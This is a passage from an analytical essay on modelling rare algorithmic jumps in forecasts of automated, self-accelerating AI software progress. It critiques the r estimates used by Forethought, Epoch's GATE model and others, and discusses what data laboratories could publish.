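The growth rates are also uncertain, but the model treats them as exact. The figure for SAT solvers is especially rough. Erdil and colleagues based it on another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and on the traditional assumption that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. Counting a broader or narrower group of authors would also change r. Each field has only one observation, so no test can show whether the model fits.

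### Other ways to model jumps

The simplest alternative is to give August 2020 its own free parameter. The ordinary steps alone would then determine β and λ, so the jump could not distort them. But a forecast from this model would include no future jumps like NNUE unless the analyst added them.

In a jump-diffusion model, small steps follow a drift-diffusion process, while jumps arrive at random and have their own distribution of sizes. Modeling the two separately avoids the main weakness of the stable process, which uses one α for both. But the analyst has to decide which changes count as jumps and estimate how often they occur.

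One jump in ten years is too little data to estimate the frequency of jumps precisely. An exact 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from one jump in about 400 years to one every 1.8 years. Ordinary steps contributed 0.49 log units a year to Stockfish's average progress. If every jump had a log gain of 0.63, jumps would add between almost nothing and 0.35 log units a year. Dividing the total by the growth in tests gives a simple ratio between 2.1 and 3.6.

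The range of possible jump sizes is even less certain. A jump ten times as large as NNUE's in log units would be slightly larger than the Transformer's. If jump sizes have a power-law tail, jumps at least that large would be 32 times rarer than jumps of at least NNUE's size if α is 1.5, and 79 times rarer if α is 1.9. If jump sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean equal to NNUE's log gain, they would be about 8,100 times rarer. We cannot tell from a single observed jump which of these is closest to the truth.

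Erdil and colleagues also mention gamma processes, whose increments are never negative. This fits the idea that software improvements are not lost, but the measured series sometimes falls, so an analyst would also have to model measurement error. Gamma processes have roughly exponential tails, which makes very large jumps extremely unlikely.

The heavy-tailed half-Cauchy priors in the four single-observation studies allow extreme values of unknowns such as β and σ, but they don't allow for jumps. Once those values are fixed, the noise is still normal and efficiency still follows a continuous path. To allow for jumps, an analyst needs a model that includes them and a prior for their frequency and size.

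Such a prior can strongly affect the result. Suppose one analyst starts with a standard uninformative prior for the frequency of jumps and, after seeing one jump in a decade, expects 1.5 per decade. Another starts with an exponential prior with a mean of one jump every five decades and, after the same decade, expects one every three decades. Their estimates differ by a factor of 4.5.

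## What rare jumps change in forecasts of self-accelerating AI progress

Forecasters who simulate AI systems improving their own software usually leave out jumps, so they don't have to choose a prior for them. They pick a value or a range for r, the returns to research effort, and calculate a smooth path from it, which accelerates if r is above 1. A wide range for r can account for luck in the historical record but not in future discoveries.

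### How current forecasts use r

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate what happens after AI systems take over all AI research while the stock of computers stays fixed. Each run draws four numbers at random:

- the initial speed-up of software progress, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8
- r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2
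- p, which measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research labour, from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3
- the room left for improvement, from 6 to 16 factors of ten

After that, the run is deterministic. Each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happens within one year, and in 18 per cent, at least ten years' worth does.

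Davidson and Houlden base their median r of 1.2 on an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which Erdil and colleagues derived from one growth rate and a model without jumps. Several adjustments, such as one for the greater ability of better-trained AI researchers, raise it to about 3. They then multiply by 9/16 to allow for fixed hardware, because Hernandez and Brown found a doubling time of 16 months at a fixed level of performance, compared with 9 months in data from a period of growing compute. This gives 1.7, which they reduce to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen.

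Hernandez and Brown's series has an effective sample size of 3.8, so its relative standard error is 51 per cent. That error would by itself put the intermediate value of 1.7 between about 0.8 and 2.5. The simulation's range for r is wide enough to include this error. But every run is still smooth, so the simulation underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge.

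*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, uses a single default. Its developers take returns of about 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and a λ of 0.4, close to the Stockfish estimate. This implies a β of 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. Research input in the model is money, so they multiply λ by 0.35 to get 0.14, which makes the return to spending 0.44. (One table gives λ as 0.0625, but only 0.14 reproduces the default for research productivity.)

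Users can change these exponents, but the equation for software progress has no random term. An optional feature makes investors unsure how much compute it takes to automate a given share of work, but it doesn't cover uncertainty about r or jumps.

Cunningham and colleagues use r to calculate how useful AI must be to its own developers before progress sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One log unit of efficiency adds about 6.5 points. If x is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point, acceleration requires:

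r × x × 6.5 > 1

With r = 1, x must exceed 15 per cent. In one survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. This gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

The required 15 per cent has no error bar, although it is inversely proportional to r. At an r of 1.8 it would fall to about 9 per cent, and the estimated gain would be just enough. The language-model record has a relative standard error of 75 per cent, so an r of 1.75 is within one standard error of 1. Leaving out a single innovation, the Transformer, lowers r to 0.41 and raises the requirement to 38 per cent, which makes today's systems seem much further from the threshold.

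Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that come from bottlenecks rather than luck. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double, and the spurt would end.

Chan and colleagues also calculate a smooth path, using the averages of λ (1.40) and β (1.01) over three subfields of AI. Under full automation, the growth rate of efficiency, A, is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

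They give several reasons why r could be wrong, including the mismatch between efficiency in training AI systems and in running them. Counts of published authors are a poor measure of research labour. Economists have also tested the underlying equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in these forecasts. These problems all concern the average, and even a correct average would not make progress smooth over the 17 months. The tenfold acceleration requires about 8.5 doublings, or a 360-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at 352-fold, so one comparable discovery could supply almost all of the required gain at once.

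### Stalls and bursts on the same average path

Take the earlier example in which ordinary progress adds 0.3 log units a year and a jump of 4 log units arrives about once a decade. The average is 0.7 log units a year. Now suppose that automation makes all research eight times faster, the median in Forethought's simulation, and that r = 1, so the average pace then stays constant. A smooth model predicts 5.6 log units in the first year, a 270-fold gain. With random jumps, the outcomes are:

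| Jumps in the first year | Probability | Log gain | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 2.4 | 11-fold |
| 1 | 36% | 6.4 | 600-fold |
| 2 | 14% | 10.4 | 33,000-fold |
| 3 or more | 5% | 14.4 or more | at least 1.8 million-fold |

Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so fitting three years of AI progress into one through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. In this example, that is 4.2 log units, and fitting ten years into one would require 14. Smooth progress always reaches 4.2 log units but never 14. With jumps, the chance of reaching 4.2 is 55 per cent, and the chance of reaching 14 is 5 per cent.

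The standard deviation shrinks slowly relative to the average, from 64 per cent after one year to 45 per cent after two. There is a 77 per cent chance of no jump over four months, so an observer could easily conclude that automation had produced little acceleration.

The initial speed-up is another large source of uncertainty. If it varies over Forethought's whole range, the relative standard deviation of first-year progress is 76 per cent without jumps and 93 per cent with them. Adding jumps to the full simulation would probably increase the 18 per cent chance of ten years of progress in one year. It could lower the 57 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year, because the typical outcome would then be below the average.

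Feedback can make early luck matter more. A jump of 4 log units equals 5.8 doublings. Under Forethought's rule, with p = 0.3 and ignoring the gradual fall in r, such a jump would double the later pace of progress if r were 2.4. If r were 0.6, it would cut the pace by more than half, because the rule assumes that a lucky discovery uses up the easier ideas. This assumption can fail, since Stockfish improved faster after its 2020 jump.

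### More research averages out small gains first

Automated researchers could test many more ideas each year. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least 2 million expert researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

Speeding up research eightfold would make ordinary progress more predictable. If a field finds an average of 12 small improvements of equal size a year, their annual total has a relative standard deviation of 29 per cent. With eight times as many improvements, this falls to 10 per cent. Large jumps that used to arrive once a decade would still arrive only 0.8 times a year on average, with a relative standard deviation of 112 per cent. Research would have to run about 1,000 times faster than before to reduce that to 10 per cent.

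If log gains are heavy-tailed, averaging reduces error even more slowly. With a tail index of 1.5, eight times as many discoveries would only halve the typical relative error.

Automation may also speed up small improvements more than large ones. Some large innovations show their value only in large training runs, and a fixed stock of computers can complete only a few of those, however many researchers there are. If ordinary progress became eight times faster but jumps still came once a decade, average first-year progress in the example would be 2.8 log units instead of 5.6, and 90 per cent of first years would have no jump.

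A METR test from July 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, gives some support for this. AI agents trying to speed up NanoGPT training found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a small model, so it is weak evidence about large discoveries.

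### Would progress be slow if compute stopped growing?

If future innovations depend on scale as much as the Transformer did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, researchers with a fixed amount of compute should expect slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and on training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

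Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Capability then stays at T² until compute grows, even if automated researchers keep finding better algorithms.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho says he thinks large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. He leans against a dramatic acceleration, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year. That is 11.5 natural-log units, about twice the Transformer's gain on the same scale.

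The best reply is that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because compute was growing, which Cunningham and colleagues call "directed technical change". If compute were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that use it well, as academic groups already do to some extent.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a small test of this idea, a search on fixed hardware produced a 31-fold speed-up. However, much of that speed-up came from existing research, and the gains soon became much smaller. Progress through better data might depend less on compute, but nobody has shown that it could continue at the same rate with compute fixed.

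### Could larger jumps be waiting?

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms include both the argument for slow progress and an argument that progress could be faster. If each level of compute makes a new pool of ideas usable, the size of past gains is weak evidence about the gains from the next pool. An acceleration that began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP might benefit from algorithms that researchers could not have found at 10^27 FLOP.

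Larger training runs make algorithms whose advantage grows with scale easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. Such an algorithm would also produce a bigger jump if it were discovered later. If researchers had found the Transformer only in 2023, its estimated 352-fold gain would have come all at once instead of growing over six years.

The weakness of this argument is that doubt about the past doesn't make the next pool any more likely to be richer than poorer. Compute also has to grow before that pool becomes usable, so the argument gives little reason to expect large jumps in an acceleration that starts with today's computers.

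Better researchers might find large innovations that people have missed at the current scale, if any exist. Forethought's simulation allows for 6 to 16 more orders of magnitude of improvement, which would be enough for two to six more innovations as large as the Transformer. Davidson and Houlden based this range on rough comparisons with human learning and describe it as a massive uncertainty. Even if the range is right, the improvements could all come in small steps.

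The arguments for slow progress and for larger jumps are compatible. Because algorithmic progress depends on compute, forecasters should expect less of it in a typical year with fixed hardware. But an extreme year is also more likely, because no one knows how well untested ideas would work. A single value of r can't represent both effects, since lowering it reduces typical and extreme outcomes together. A forecaster would need a slower steady rate and a separate, very uncertain rate of large jumps.

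### Which new data would help?

Epoch AI suggests repeating ablation experiments at larger scales, testing how researchers perform with limited compute, and estimating progress in the later stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues list data that laboratories could publish and experiments they could run. Most of these would give better measurements of innovations already in the record:

| Data or experiment | What it would measure better | Additional large innovations |
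|---|---|---|
| Ablations at larger scales | Gains from known innovations | None |
| Efficiency at several scales | How far those gains depend on compute | None |
| Research spending by type | Growth of research input | None |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Recent software progress | Any since 2024 |
| Compute used in later training | Gains from reasoning and similar methods | Perhaps one |
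| Randomly assigned staff and compute | Returns on ordinary research | Few, unless the trial is huge |

Better measurements could still change the forecasts. Larger ablations might show whether the Transformer's gain is closer to 7, which would make the effective sample size at least 10, or to 352, which would make it about 2.

Spending data could change r considerably. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research input as a spending-weighted average of growth in staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They cite an OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If such use made up 5 per cent of research spending, growth at that rate would raise the growth of total research input from 1.10 to about 1.50 log units a year. With efficiency still tripling annually, r would fall from 1 to 0.73. There are no public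 figures for the actual share of spending.

Measuring later training would add at most a few observations. If reasoning counts as one more innovation with a log gain of 2.3, the effective sample size of the language-model record rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

Randomised trials could add largely independent searches for algorithmic improvements, but they would have to be enormous to observe rare discoveries. Suppose a field of 5,000 researchers makes one discovery like the Transformer every five years, or one per 25,000 researcher-years. A one-year trial with 50 teams of ten people would have a 2 per cent chance of producing another, so it could measure the returns on ordinary research well but would provide almost no information about jumps.

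Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make such trials cheaper. AI labour might eventually supply enough research effort, but copies of the same model may try similar ideas, and each team would need large training runs to recognise a scale-dependent innovation. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. This would yield informed opinions about returns but no new discoveries to count.

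Laboratories' internal records could be more useful, because a list of every improvement a laboratory had tested, including the failures, with the gain from each at several scales, would show how the sizes of innovations are distributed. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory, standardised reporting on AI research, including efficiency gains and the share of contributions that AI systems make, because voluntary reporting is incomplete. Analysts who combined such records would have to count an innovation once even if several laboratories had copied it.
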